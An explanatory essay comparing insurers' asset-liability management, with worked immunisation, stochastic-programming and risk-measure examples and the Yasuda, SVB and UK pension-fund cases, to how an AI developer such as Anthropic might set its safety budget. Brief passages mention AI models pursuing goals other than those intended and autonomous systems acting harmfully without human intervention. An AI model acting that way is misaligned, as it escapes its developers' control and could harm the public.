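# Can asset-liability management guide how much AI developers spend on safety?

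## What is asset-liability management, and why compare it with safety spending?

Asset-liability management (ALM) means managing what an institution owns and what it owes together, so that it can meet its obligations across many possible futures. Life insurers and pension funds depend on it most, because they take in money today for payments they may not owe until decades later. The Society of Actuaries' *Professional Actuarial Specialty Guide* (2003) defines ALM as the continuing work of "formulating, implementing, monitoring and revising strategies" for assets and liabilities, to pursue an organisation's financial objectives within its risk tolerance. The guide recommends ALM to any organisation that invests to meet future cash needs, and its examples include banks, pension plans and derivatives dealers who adjust their positions throughout the trading day.

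Companies that develop advanced AI also commit resources now against losses that may come later. They divide money, staff and computing power between making their models more capable and making them safer. Safety spending is whatever they use to make AI systems less likely to cause harm or to limit the harm. They have no accepted rule for how much should go to each. Actuaries have worked on a similar problem for more than seventy years, and their mathematics is precise enough to show where their method stops working.

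### What an insurer owns and owes

An asset is anything that will bring money in, such as a bond, a share or a building. A liability is an obligation to pay, such as a pension, an insurance claim or a court award. Even a grave harm is not a liability in this sense if nobody can demand payment for it.

Assets and liabilities fall due at different dates, so an actuary first converts them to present value, the sum that would grow to the payment if invested today. At an interest rate i, a payment of C due in t years has a present value of C / (1 + i)^t. At 4%, $100 due in a year is worth $96.15 now. When interest rates fall, present values rise because a larger sum is needed today to reach the same payment. The effect is strongest for distant payments.

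Surplus is the value of the assets minus the value of the liabilities. A reserve is what an insurer sets aside for the losses it expects, and capital is what it holds beyond reserves to absorb losses worse than expected. For example, a motor insurer with $100m of assets that expects to pay $80m in claims has a reserve of $80m and a surplus of $20m, which serves as its capital. If claims come to $95m, the company uses $15m of its capital and stays in business, but if they come to $105m, some claimants are not paid in full.

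Duration is the average wait until a set of payments arrives, with each date weighted by the present value of its payment:

D = Σ t·PV(t) / Σ PV(t)

A single payment due in five years has a duration of five years. A bond that pays interest every year has a duration shorter than its life, since some of the money arrives before the bond matures. Duration also measures sensitivity to interest rates. If rates rise by one percentage point, a payment with a duration of five years loses a little under 5% of its present value.

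### Redington's conditions

The British actuary Frank Redington used these quantities to work out how an insurer should invest so that a general change in interest rates does not harm its existing business. Redington (1952), in *Review of the Principles of Life-Office Valuations*, called the solution immunisation. Redington (1982), in *The Origin of Immunisation*, recalled that most actuaries had until then taken matching to mean buying assets that matured when the liabilities did. Governments' attempts to hold interest rates down had exposed the flaw in this approach. If rates fell far enough, the liabilities would gain much more value than the assets, and the insurer could fail. Redington's remedy was to give assets and liabilities the same "centres of gravity" in time. At 2.5% interest, a company that owes a payment in ten years therefore needs an interest-paying bond that runs for about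 eleven and a half years.

The derivation is short. Let A(t) be the money that the assets bring in during year t, L(t) the money that goes out, and δ the interest rate, compounded continuously. The surplus is

S(δ) = Σ [A(t) − L(t)]·e^(−δt)

and if the rate moves by a small amount ε, Taylor's theorem gives

S(δ + ε) = S(δ) + ε·S′(δ) + ½ε²·S″(δ) + …

Immunisation sets S and S′ to zero and makes S″ positive. Since ε² is positive whichever way rates move, a small move in either direction then produces a small gain. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Issues Paper on Asset-Liability Management* (2006) puts the same conditions in words:

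1. The assets and the liabilities have equal present values.
2. They have equal durations.
3. The assets have greater convexity, which is the rate at which duration changes as interest rates change. In Redington's terms, the incoming payments lie further apart in time, around their average date, than the outgoing ones.

Suppose that a fund owes $100m in five years and the interest rate is 4%. The present value of the debt is $82.19m. The fund puts half of that sum into a two-year zero-coupon bond, which makes one payment at the end and none before, and half into an eight-year one. The bonds will pay $44.45m and $56.24m. Their average duration is five years, the same as the debt's, and their payments fall three years either side of it. Now let the rate change once, today, for every maturity. In millions of dollars, rounded:

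| Interest rate | Two-year bond | Eight-year bond | Total assets | Liability | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 41.898 | 44.399 | 86.297 | 86.261 | 0.036 |
| 4% | 41.096 | 41.096 | 82.193 | 82.193 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 40.317 | 38.068 | 78.385 | 78.353 | 0.032 |

The fund ends up about $0.03m ahead whether rates rise or fall. At 3%, it earns less than planned when the two-year bond matures and it reinvests the proceeds for three years. But in year five it sells the other bond three years early for more than planned, and the higher price slightly outweighs the lost interest. At 5%, the fund earns more interest than planned and sells the bond for less, and the extra interest slightly outweighs the lower price. Either way, it ends year five with $100.04m against a debt of $100m.

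### Where immunisation breaks

Interest rates of different maturities do not all move together. If they did, anyone could collect the gain in the example at no risk. Redington assumed a single rate of interest for every term, and the protection depends heavily on that assumption. If the five-year rate stays at 4% while the two-year rate falls to 3.5% and the eight-year rate rises to 4.5%, the same portfolio is worth $81.04m against a liability of $82.19m. The shortfall of $1.15m is about thirty times the gain in the table. In *Asset Liability Management Techniques and Practices for Insurance Companies*, a chapter for the International Actuarial Association, Gilbert (2025) gives a starker example, in which an insurer with matched duration and convexity could lose as much from a tilt of 0.07 percentage points as from a fall of a full point across all maturities.

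Durations also change. After the fall to 3%, the assets in the example have a duration of 5.09 years while the debt's is still five, so the fund has to trade to restore the match. Gilbert recounts that during the long period of low interest rates early this century, some life insurers that had matched durations still broke the risk limits set by their own boards, because the duration of their liabilities lengthened faster than that of their assets. Equal durations also don't fully protect an existing surplus. In one of Gilbert's examples, an insurer with equal durations sees its surplus drop from 10 to 7.5 when rates rise by one percentage point, because assets and liabilities fall by the same percentage and the assets are larger. (Redington had avoided this by investing any excess assets separately.) When rates rise, policyholders may also cash in their policies to invest elsewhere, and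 the insurer must then sell bonds at a loss to pay them.

Insurers therefore also simulate many scenarios, each a possible future path of the quantities that drive assets and liabilities. Redington himself warned in 1952 that the theory is hard, and often impossible, to put into practice, and that an immunised fund forgoes profits as well as avoiding losses.

### The comparison with an AI developer

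Safety spending resembles asset-liability management in its timing and uncertainty. A developer chooses today how much to spend on guarding against harms of unknown size, much as an insurer chooses today what to hold against claims of unknown size. Either can choose too little and still look prudent for years. Greater caution lowers the insurer's returns and slows the developer's progress.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply ALM to an AI developer's safety budget. The nearest proposals borrow from related areas of finance. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis, so that riskier AI deployments require more budget, time and independent auditing for safety. Chatwell (2026), a former investment-bank trader, proposes in *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk lessons from trading post* that developers hold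 capital in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned, meaning that the models pursue something other than what people intend. Chatwell's illustrative scale runs from 1–3% of the revenue from a narrow, formally verified model to 20–35% or more for a powerful one whose reasoning nobody can verify. Other work draws on insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory catastrophe cover, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

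Economists have also modelled the spending decision directly, without actuarial methods. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and studies how the split affects risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a similar model around the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows. This matters for any comparison with ALM, because Redington could calculate how much an eight-year bond gains when rates fall by a point, while nobody can yet calculate how much harm an extra $10m of safety research prevents.

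Whether ALM could still guide the budget depends on four things that the method needs and that insurers mostly take for granted.

1. It needs liabilities that someone can list. A life insurer has its policies and a pension fund has its members. The list can be long and strange and still serve: *The Asset Liability Management problem of a nuclear operator* (2016) applies ALM to a power company whose obligations stretch up to a century ahead. Too few investments exist that would protect the operator against inflation and long-term interest rates over such a span, so it cannot match its payments one by one. It does at least know which plants it will have to decommission.

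2. It needs losses that someone can give probabilities. Actuaries have good tables for deaths and much weaker ones for almost everything else. Redington wrote of an "expanding funnel of doubt" about future interest rates, and thirty years later concluded that an actuary's valuation of a long contract is only a conditional statement, true if its assumptions are. Some liabilities defeat even that. Gilbert observes that nobody yet has a reliable risk distribution for American asbestos claims, although insurers have decades of them on file.

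3. It needs assets that pay when the loss falls due. In the bond example the assets gained value in exactly the circumstances that made the debt more expensive, and Gilbert restricts immunisation to predictable liabilities that depend largely on the same financial variables as the assets. Some charitable funders have considered a looser version called mission hedging, in which a climate foundation, say, buys oil shares so that it has the most money when emissions run highest. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* tests the idea for funders of AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Extra investment in AI companies as a hedge usually, though not always, came out worse than a portfolio chosen only for its balance of risk and return.

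4. It needs an institution that survives to pay. Capital makes survival likely, up to the size of loss that the capital can absorb. For anything much larger, insurers have relied on refusing the risk. Redington counted the covering of war risks, alongside mismatched assets, among the few dangers to solvency that a life office could control, and an office controls it by leaving war out of its policies. A developer cannot write that kind of exclusion for harm to strangers. If the damages exceed what the company can pay, as an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out, the victims absorb the shortfall.

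## How do simulated scenarios become a decision?

Stochastic ALM covers the risks that immunisation leaves out. A computer generates hundreds or thousands of scenarios in which share prices, inflation and policyholders' behaviour vary along with interest rates. The institution then looks for an adjustable plan that meets its obligations in nearly all of them. According to *Evolution of Asset-Liability Management Across Market Eras* (Akhtari, 2026), few insurers worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis. More did so afterwards, and they added cases such as a "Japan scenario", in which interest rates stay low for much longer than expected. An AI developer using this method to set its safety budget would have to supply an input at every step.

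### Simulate, choose, measure, revise

The work runs in a loop:

1. Build a scenario generator, a model that produces random but consistent paths for interest rates, share prices and whatever else drives the balance sheet.
2. Run the assets and the liabilities along the same paths. Interest rates move both, and separate simulations would lose that link.
3. Choose an allocation of money among the assets.
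4. Measure how often the plan falls short, when, and by how much.
5. Revise the allocation and run it again.

*Combining a Matheuristic with Simulation for Risk Management of Stochastic Assets* (2020) sets out a simple version for life insurers. The computer picks the cheapest assets whose average values exceed the liabilities by a safety margin. It then simulates uncertain returns and payments, estimates the chance that the insurer can pay everyone, and adjusts the margin before picking again. Each group of liabilities has its own assets, and if group i fails with probability f_i, the chance of paying everyone is

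r = Π (1 − f_i)

If ten groups each fail 1% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten pay is 90.4%. But a market crash would tend to make them fail together, and this correlation raises both the chance that all ten pay and the chance that all ten fail.

So a lot depends on how the generator links one market to another. Ziemba, Geyer and colleagues, in *InnoALM*, describe a model for Innovest, the Austrian firm that manages Siemens's pension fund there. In normal times, US shares and European bonds have a correlation of 0.24, meaning that they rise and fall together slightly. In a crash the correlation turns negative (−0.18), and US share prices swing about half as widely again. The team compared the model's opening allocation with and without such periods:

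| Scenarios include | European shares | US shares | European bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal markets only | 5.3% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Declining markets and crashes too | 46.2% | 49.6% | 4.2% |
| The same, with extreme share returns more common | 56.1% | 26.2% | 17.7% |

Crashes lowered the model's recommended holding of bonds, which few trustees would have guessed. All three plans assume that shares return 12–13% a year on average, which the team took from data for 1986–2000, a very good period for shares. Even with returns that high, the third plan missed its target of 7.5% annual growth in 41% of scenarios after one year and in 11% after ten. When the team added Innovest's own limits (at most 40% in shares, at least 40% in eurobonds), the ten-year miss rate doubled to 22%.

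*Resources for ALM Practitioners* (Rudolph and Evans, 2025) reports a survey of insurers. Most of those that replied were comfortable with the interest-rate generators they use, but too few replied for the result to be strong evidence.

### A decision at every branch

Simulation can show how a plan performs, but not which plan to try next. In *Global Asset Liability Management*, Dempster, Germano and colleagues (2002) saw this as the method's main drawback and proposed adding optimisation. The usual tool is multi-stage stochastic programming, which finds the best decisions for every point in a branching set of futures together.

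The futures form a tree that starts today and splits at each date into the things that might happen next. Each point in the tree is a node, and each route from start to finish is a scenario. For a node n, let

- p_n be the probability of reaching it;
- a(n) be the node just before it;
- x_{i,n} be the money that the institution puts into asset i there;
- R_{i,n} be what each dollar put into asset i at a(n) has become by n;
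- C_n be the money arriving from outside, such as premiums, and L_n the payments due;
- u_n be the shortfall, the extra money that the institution must find in order to pay in full.

The programme chooses every x and every u, none of them negative, to maximise

Σ_{final n} p_n·(Σ_i x_{i,n}) − Σ_n p_n·k(u_n)

subject, at every node, to

Σ_i R_{i,n}·x_{i,a(n)} + C_n + u_n = L_n + Σ_i x_{i,n}

The first line is the average wealth left at the end, minus a penalty k for shortfalls along the way. The second line is the cash balance, which requires the current value of the old investments plus new money to equal payments plus new investments. At the start there are no old investments, and C is the opening fund.

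A decision may use only what the institution knows at that node, a rule known as non-anticipativity. The rule holds automatically here because all scenarios that pass through a node share a single x for each asset. A programmer who writes a separate decision x_{i,t}(s) for each scenario s has to add the constraint that x_{i,t}(s) = x_{i,t}(s′) whenever s and s′ are identical up to date t.

The probabilities are inputs, and nothing that the institution buys changes them. That assumption is fair for an insurer choosing among bonds but poor for a developer whose safety research aims to change the odds of harm.

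Suppose a fund has $100m and owes $90m in two years. Each year, shares either gain 30% or lose 20%, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. The fund cannot borrow to invest, and each dollar of shortfall carries a penalty of four. The best plan starts with $50m in shares and $50m in cash.

- If shares rise, the fund has 50 × 1.3 + 50 = $115m. It can lose a fifth of that and still pay its debt, so it moves everything into shares.
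- If shares fall, it has 50 × 0.8 + 50 = $90m, exactly what it owes, so it moves everything into cash.

A bigger bet in the first year would leave the fund below $90m after a fall. The table compares this plan with a fund that goes back to half shares and half cash after the first year, in millions of dollars before either pays its debt:

| Shares in years one and two | Plan from the programme | Always half and half |
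|---|---|---|
| Rise, rise | 149.5 | 132.3 |
| Rise, fall | 92.0 | 103.5 |
| Fall, rise | 90.0 | 103.5 |
| Fall, fall | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| Average | 105.4 | 105.1 |

The programme's plan always covers the debt and has a slightly higher average, though it does worse when a good year and a bad year offset each other. Without the non-anticipativity rule, the plan would hold shares in every good year and cash in every bad one, giving an average of $132m that no real fund could earn.

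The plan is safe only for the scenarios in its tree. It puts everything into shares after a good year because the tree contains no fall worse than 20%. If shares then fell by 30%, the fund would have $80.5m and be $9.5m short.

### Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and Solvency II

To decide how much capital to hold, an institution also needs a figure for how bad the bad scenarios are. For a loss X and a confidence level α, value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) are

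VaR_α = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

ES_α = 1/(1 − α) · ∫_α^1 VaR_v dv

Value-at-risk is the loss exceeded with a probability of no more than 1 − α, and expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of outcomes. Take ten equally likely simulated losses in millions of dollars, where a minus sign means a gain:

−6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5, 12, 40

Eight of the ten losses are $5m or less, so the value-at-risk at 80% is $5m. The worst two are $12m and $40m, so the expected shortfall is their average, $26m. If the largest loss were $400m instead of $40m, expected shortfall would rise to $206m but value-at-risk would stay at $5m, so value-at-risk is a poor guide to rare catastrophes.

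Ziemba (2003), in *The Stochastic Programming Approach to Asset, Liability, and Wealth Management*, criticises both measures. Value-at-risk ignores how far a loss goes past the threshold. Expected shortfall counts every extra dollar equally, although for most organisations the damage grows faster than the loss. It therefore treats losses of $12m and $40m the same as two losses of $26m. Ziemba prefers a convex penalty k, which rises more steeply as the shortfall grows. If the penalty is 1 per dollar on the first $20m and 5 per dollar on the rest, losses of $12m and $40m have a total penalty of 132 million, compared with 100 million for two losses of $26m.

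European Union regulators nonetheless chose value-at-risk for Solvency II, the rules that have governed insurers there since 2016. An insurer must hold capital equal to the 99.5% value-at-risk of its own funds (roughly its surplus) over one year. The Bank of England's *Bank staff paper* (2023) describes the equivalent British standard as a one-in-200-year loss. If an insurer simulates the coming year 10,000 times, its required capital equals the 51st-largest loss, since 50 losses, or 0.5%, are worse. Large insurers often run such models with their supervisor's approval, while others apply a standard formula with prescribed shocks.

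If the model is right, the years are independent and the insurer restores its capital every year, a 0.5% annual chance of a loss beyond the requirement becomes a chance of about 5% over ten years and 14% over thirty. The standard does not limit how large that loss may be. No one has the many centuries of relevant data needed to check a one-in-200-year estimate, so insurers extrapolate from much shorter records.

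### A Japanese insurer that changed its investments

Yasuda Fire and Marine, then Japan's second-largest property and casualty insurer, was selling more and more policies that doubled as savings accounts. It had to earn enough investment income each year to pay the interest on these policies, and it also wanted to increase its wealth over the long run. Its existing mean-variance model weighed average return against the variability of returns, but could not represent a year in which total returns were adequate and income was too low.

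In 1991, Yasuda and the Frank Russell Company, an American investment consultancy, replaced it with a multi-stage stochastic programme. Bricker, in *R-Y Kasai Model*, gives its equations in compact form. The tree splits eight ways in the first quarter, four ways over the rest of that year, four ways in the second year and two ways over years three to five, with a single branch for everything after that. This gives 8 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 256 scenarios. The shortfall u is a shortfall of income:

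Σ_j r_{j,t+1}·w_{j,t} + u_{t+1} − v_{t+1} = g_{t+1}·L_t

Here w is the amount held in asset j, r is the income it yields, g is the rate of interest due on the policies, L is the value of the policies, and v is any surplus income. With seven asset classes, the full problem had about 31,000 constraints and 44,000 variables and took three hours to solve. The team first planned ten periods and 2,048 scenarios, which was more than the computers of the time could handle.

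*The Russell-Yasuda Kasai Model* (Cariño, Kent and colleagues, 1994) reports that the strategy earned an extra 0.42 percentage points of income, or ¥8.7bn ($79m), over the fiscal years 1991 and 1992. Ziemba, who designed the model, puts the advantage in total return over the old mean-variance strategy at only 0.05 points, or $9m. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from earning returns as income instead of as rises in price. The policies required income, and the old model could not account for that requirement.

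An advantage of 0.05 points over two years could easily be luck, and it was measured against what the old strategy would have earned, not against another insurer's results. Better evidence that the method changed decisions comes from inside the company. The deputy president, Kunihiko Sasamoto, called the model "the core of all asset/liability work for the firm", and managers began to define risk as a concrete shortfall instead of a standard deviation.

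### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had ordinary liabilities, mostly deposits from technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-dated US government bonds and mortgage securities while interest rates were very low. When rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and depositors began to withdraw money. About 94% of the deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), so large depositors had good reason to leave early.

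One measure in SVB's model estimated how far the value of the bank's assets minus liabilities would fall if rates rose, and the bank had been breaking its own limits on that measure on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* found no evidence that the full board knew about this. In April 2022, on thin evidence, managers assumed that depositors would keep their money at the bank for longer. This lengthened the deposits' estimated duration and brought it closer to that of the bonds, so reported risk fell although the bank had not sold any bonds. Between March and July, managers also removed hedges against rising rates because the hedges would have reduced income if rates fell.

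SVB's managers treated withdrawals in much the same way. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and by the end of August it was about $18bn short of what its 30-day test required. In October, managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the requirement by about $13bn. Bloomberg Law noticed that the bank's last annual report left out a measure of asset and liability values that it had published for ten years.

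On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8bn loss on securities it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40bn the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100bn the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have come to about 85% of all deposits. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The US deposit insurance fund lost an estimated $16.1bn.

This was mainly a failure of governance. The Federal Reserve found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. Those managers also changed the model when they disliked its results. The model itself was crude. It tested only equal changes in rates across all maturities, and nobody compared its past forecasts with what had happened. The scenarios were also too mild, since the withdrawal test placed much of the outflow between days 31 and 90. A run this fast had little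 precedent, though. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19bn over 16 days. Even so, better scenarios would probably have helped little, because the bank overrode the ones it had.

### British pension funds, 2022

Liability-driven investment (LDI) helps a pension fund's assets move in line with the pensions it has promised, as Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained. The funds mostly use gilts (British government bonds) and derivatives. Many borrowed to do this, which let them match their liabilities and still keep money in shares.

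Suppose a pension fund has £100m of its own, borrows £200m and buys £300m of gilts with a duration of 20 years. If yields rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose about £60m. That leaves the fund with £40m of its own money, so its debt rises from twice that amount to five times, and its lenders ask for more collateral. The pensions also become cheaper to provide, perhaps by more than £60m, but the fund cannot use that saving as collateral.

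In September 2022, many funds were in this position at once. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than 0.35 percentage points on each of two days, when the largest daily rise since 2000 had been 0.29. The rise over four days was more than twice the previous record. Funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and brought more demands for collateral. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying gilts, and 30-year yields fell by more than a full point that day.

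The valuation model was broadly right here, since assets and liabilities did fall together, but the scenarios failed. Wilkins (2024), a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, points out that many funds had not imagined a shock of this size and had not adjusted their buffers as yields changed. Simulating a larger shock would still have missed part of the problem if the simulation treated yields as independent of the funds' actions, because together the funds were large enough to move yields. Governance made the problem worse for smaller pension schemes that shared pooled LDI funds, and many of these schemes could not deliver collateral in time.

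The Bank of England now wants LDI funds to be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. About 0.8 points cover the ordinary volatility of a fund's own holdings, and about 1.7 cover a one-in-100-year shock lasting five days, the time within which pension schemes should be able to deliver collateral. Pensions Expert's *What the next gilts market shock could look like* reports that a later exercise by the Bank found LDI funds had become more resilient. But the same calculation a month before the September 2022 shock would probably have produced a much smaller buffer. The one-in-100-year shock is about as large as the one that September, and no four-day rise on record before then had been even half as big.

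## What does an AI developer own, owe and spend on safety?

Silicon Valley Bank and the British pension funds could at least list what they owned and owed. Among AI developers, the clearest such list comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 26 October 2026 it filed a Form S-1, the registration statement an American company submits before first selling shares to the public, and a week later it added results for July to September. Google and Meta also publish accounts, but AI is only one of their businesses.

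### What Anthropic owns

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and an available credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Only the cash and investments are assets, because a credit line is permission to borrow. The company's public offering on 19 November raised $81.3bn (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), some of which went to existing shareholders who sold shares. If they sold as many as Anthropic (2026) had planned when it began marketing the offering, they received about $2bn and the company received the rest, before fees. Anthropic therefore has roughly $225bn to draw on, ignoring anything it has earned or spent since September. It had also arranged a conditional private placement of $26bn (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70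 to $78 as Roadshow Begins*).

Anthropic will have to pay most of its future bills from revenue it has not yet earned. Revenue reached $17.0bn in the third quarter, up from $11.6bn in the second and $1.4bn a year earlier. Unlike a bond issuer, who must pay bondholders, almost no customer is obliged to keep buying Claude. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from customers who pay for what they use and can use less next month.

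The company made an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter, after a profit of $974m in the second. It attributed the loss to renting $5.0bn of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than renting it years ahead, and to a $2.0bn non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3bn, but $21.9bn of that came from a change in the value of notes and similar securities that investors could mostly exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the notes, which accountants count as a liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the same point about a loss of about $80bn in the first half of the year, when the company's cash flow was positive. An actuary planning for cash payments would leave out such notes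 because Anthropic settles them in shares.

### What Anthropic owes under contract

The October filing left the company's total spending commitments blank, and reports of the figure differ widely. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417bn of computing contracts to $125–150bn of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800bn. Forlini separately lists up to $120.5bn for computing power from SpaceX and $125.2bn of rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic. Adding these to Forlini's total gives $788–813bn, which probably explains Mowshowitz's higher figure, although neither writer sets out that sum and some items may overlap.

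The November amendment supersedes both figures. Anthropic has committed to pay $895.4bn, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Another $150–175bn may follow under arrangements that have no fixed price. Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the computers. About $213.8bn of the arrangements are either cancellable by Anthropic or dependent on conditions not yet met.

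Redington would have recognised these liabilities, which have amounts, creditors and approximate dates. The table discounts them at 4%, assuming payments are spread evenly within each period. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Payments due | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 68 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 341 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 287 |
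| Total | 895.4 | 696 |

The debt has a duration of a little under six years, and a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut its present value by about $37bn. Interest rates are a secondary concern here, though. Anthropic would need about $696bn in bonds to immunise the debt, but it has a third of that and is relying on growth instead.

If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in $288bn, which with its $225bn makes $513bn. Its commitments up to then come to $447.5bn, leaving about $66bn for everything else. In the second quarter it spent about $5bn on things other than computing power, and at that rate these other costs would come to $85bn. The company would run out of money before 2031 unless it borrowed more or ended some contracts. This is only a rough test. Some of the other costs are share awards that use no cash, but the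 test also leaves out the arrangements without a fixed price, which would add to spending.

Flat revenue is a pessimistic assumption for a company whose sales grew 47% in a single quarter. Still, stochastic ALM is designed for this kind of problem. A full model would let revenue, computing prices and customers' behaviour vary together, and would optimise which contracts to sign or end at each node. Modellers would need to take particular care with scenarios in which demand for AI falls, because revenue would shrink while the take-or-pay contracts stayed in force.

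OpenAI's public figures are harder to put on a balance sheet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4tn over eight years and expected to end that year with annualised revenue above $20bn. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600bn on computing power by 2030. The $1.4tn and $600bn figures cover different periods, and an actuary would want to know how much of each sum OpenAI must pay whatever happens.

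### Lawsuits and indemnities

Legal claims become liabilities with amounts and dates only late in a dispute. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Until then, the claim may appear only as a warning in the text of the company's financial reports.

In the best-known claim against Anthropic, authors sued the company for downloading pirated copies of their books. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5bn, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, in instalments over about two years. American law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending on the conduct, so before the settlement the same books could have cost Anthropic anything from $375m to $75bn. The highest figure was 200 times the lowest, even though there was a known list of victims and a published scale of damages.

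Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement also did not end the company's exposure to copyright claims. Anthropic maintains that training models on copyrighted work is fair use, which requires no permission. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) notes that the company also warns investors it could be liable.

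Sellers found two further items with no amount attached. One is a demand for information, which may or may not lead to a penalty, from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition regulator. The other is a set of indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's legal losses, for example if a third party sues a customer over what Claude produced. Anthropic's indemnities are uncapped, so they are in effect insurance policies with no upper limit.

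An insurer would hold a reserve against such promises, based on the frequency and cost of past claims. But one copyright ruling could lead to claims from many customers at once. An actuary could still model this class, with wide margins, because most of the losses are financial, the claimants can sue, and courts produce a growing record of awards.

### The harm with no amount or date

Anthropic also warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's concern that increasingly autonomous systems could act harmfully, at scale and without human intervention. People could also misuse its models for cyberattacks or in biology.

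Anthropic warns that the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI-related incident may be beyond any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". It also says that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that such losses could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity.

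A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a danger is, because companies list every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for keeping quiet. But the warning does show that Anthropic doesn't count on insurance to pay for its worst case.

Only part of this harm is a liability for the developer. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, the injured might win damages from Anthropic, up to what it could pay. After the very worst outcomes, nobody would be left to sue, so Anthropic would owe no damages for them.

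Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people materially affected by its conduct and against a stated public benefit. The directors must therefore consider the people whom an accident would harm, but Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over that balance. Those people still have no claim that would appear in the accounts.

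Put together, the balance sheet looks like this:

| Item | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, investments and credit line, including share sale | about $225bn | now |
| Future revenue | $68bn a year at the third quarter's rate | uncertain |
| Contracts with fixed commitments | $895.4bn | up to 2045 |
| Computing arrangements without a fixed price | $150–175bn | as suppliers deliver |
| Copyright settlement | $1.5bn | instalments |
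| Other legal claims and indemnities | unknown | unknown |
| Catastrophic harm | unknown | unknown |

An optimiser given this table would mainly optimise the computing contracts. It would count safety research as an expense that lowers final wealth, because the losses that the research might prevent are in the two rows without numbers. Before it would recommend any safety spending, somebody would have to fill in those rows by judgement, and the recommended budget would then depend almost entirely on their estimates.

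### How much goes to safety

Anthropic's accounts list its computing costs, but the most useful figure for safety comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company published these measurements in September 2026, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to slow down together. They cover how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic says it included computing power because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

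Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%. The two shares may overlap, since Anthropic's models now do some of the company's safety research.

This is the company's own estimate for a single week, and a large training run starting or ending could change it. Anthropic also cautions that safety work needs less computing power than work on capabilities. Someone examining how an existing model behaves may need only a few chips, while training its successor takes many thousands. A laboratory could therefore have a fifth of its researchers working on safety but give them only a small share of its computing power.

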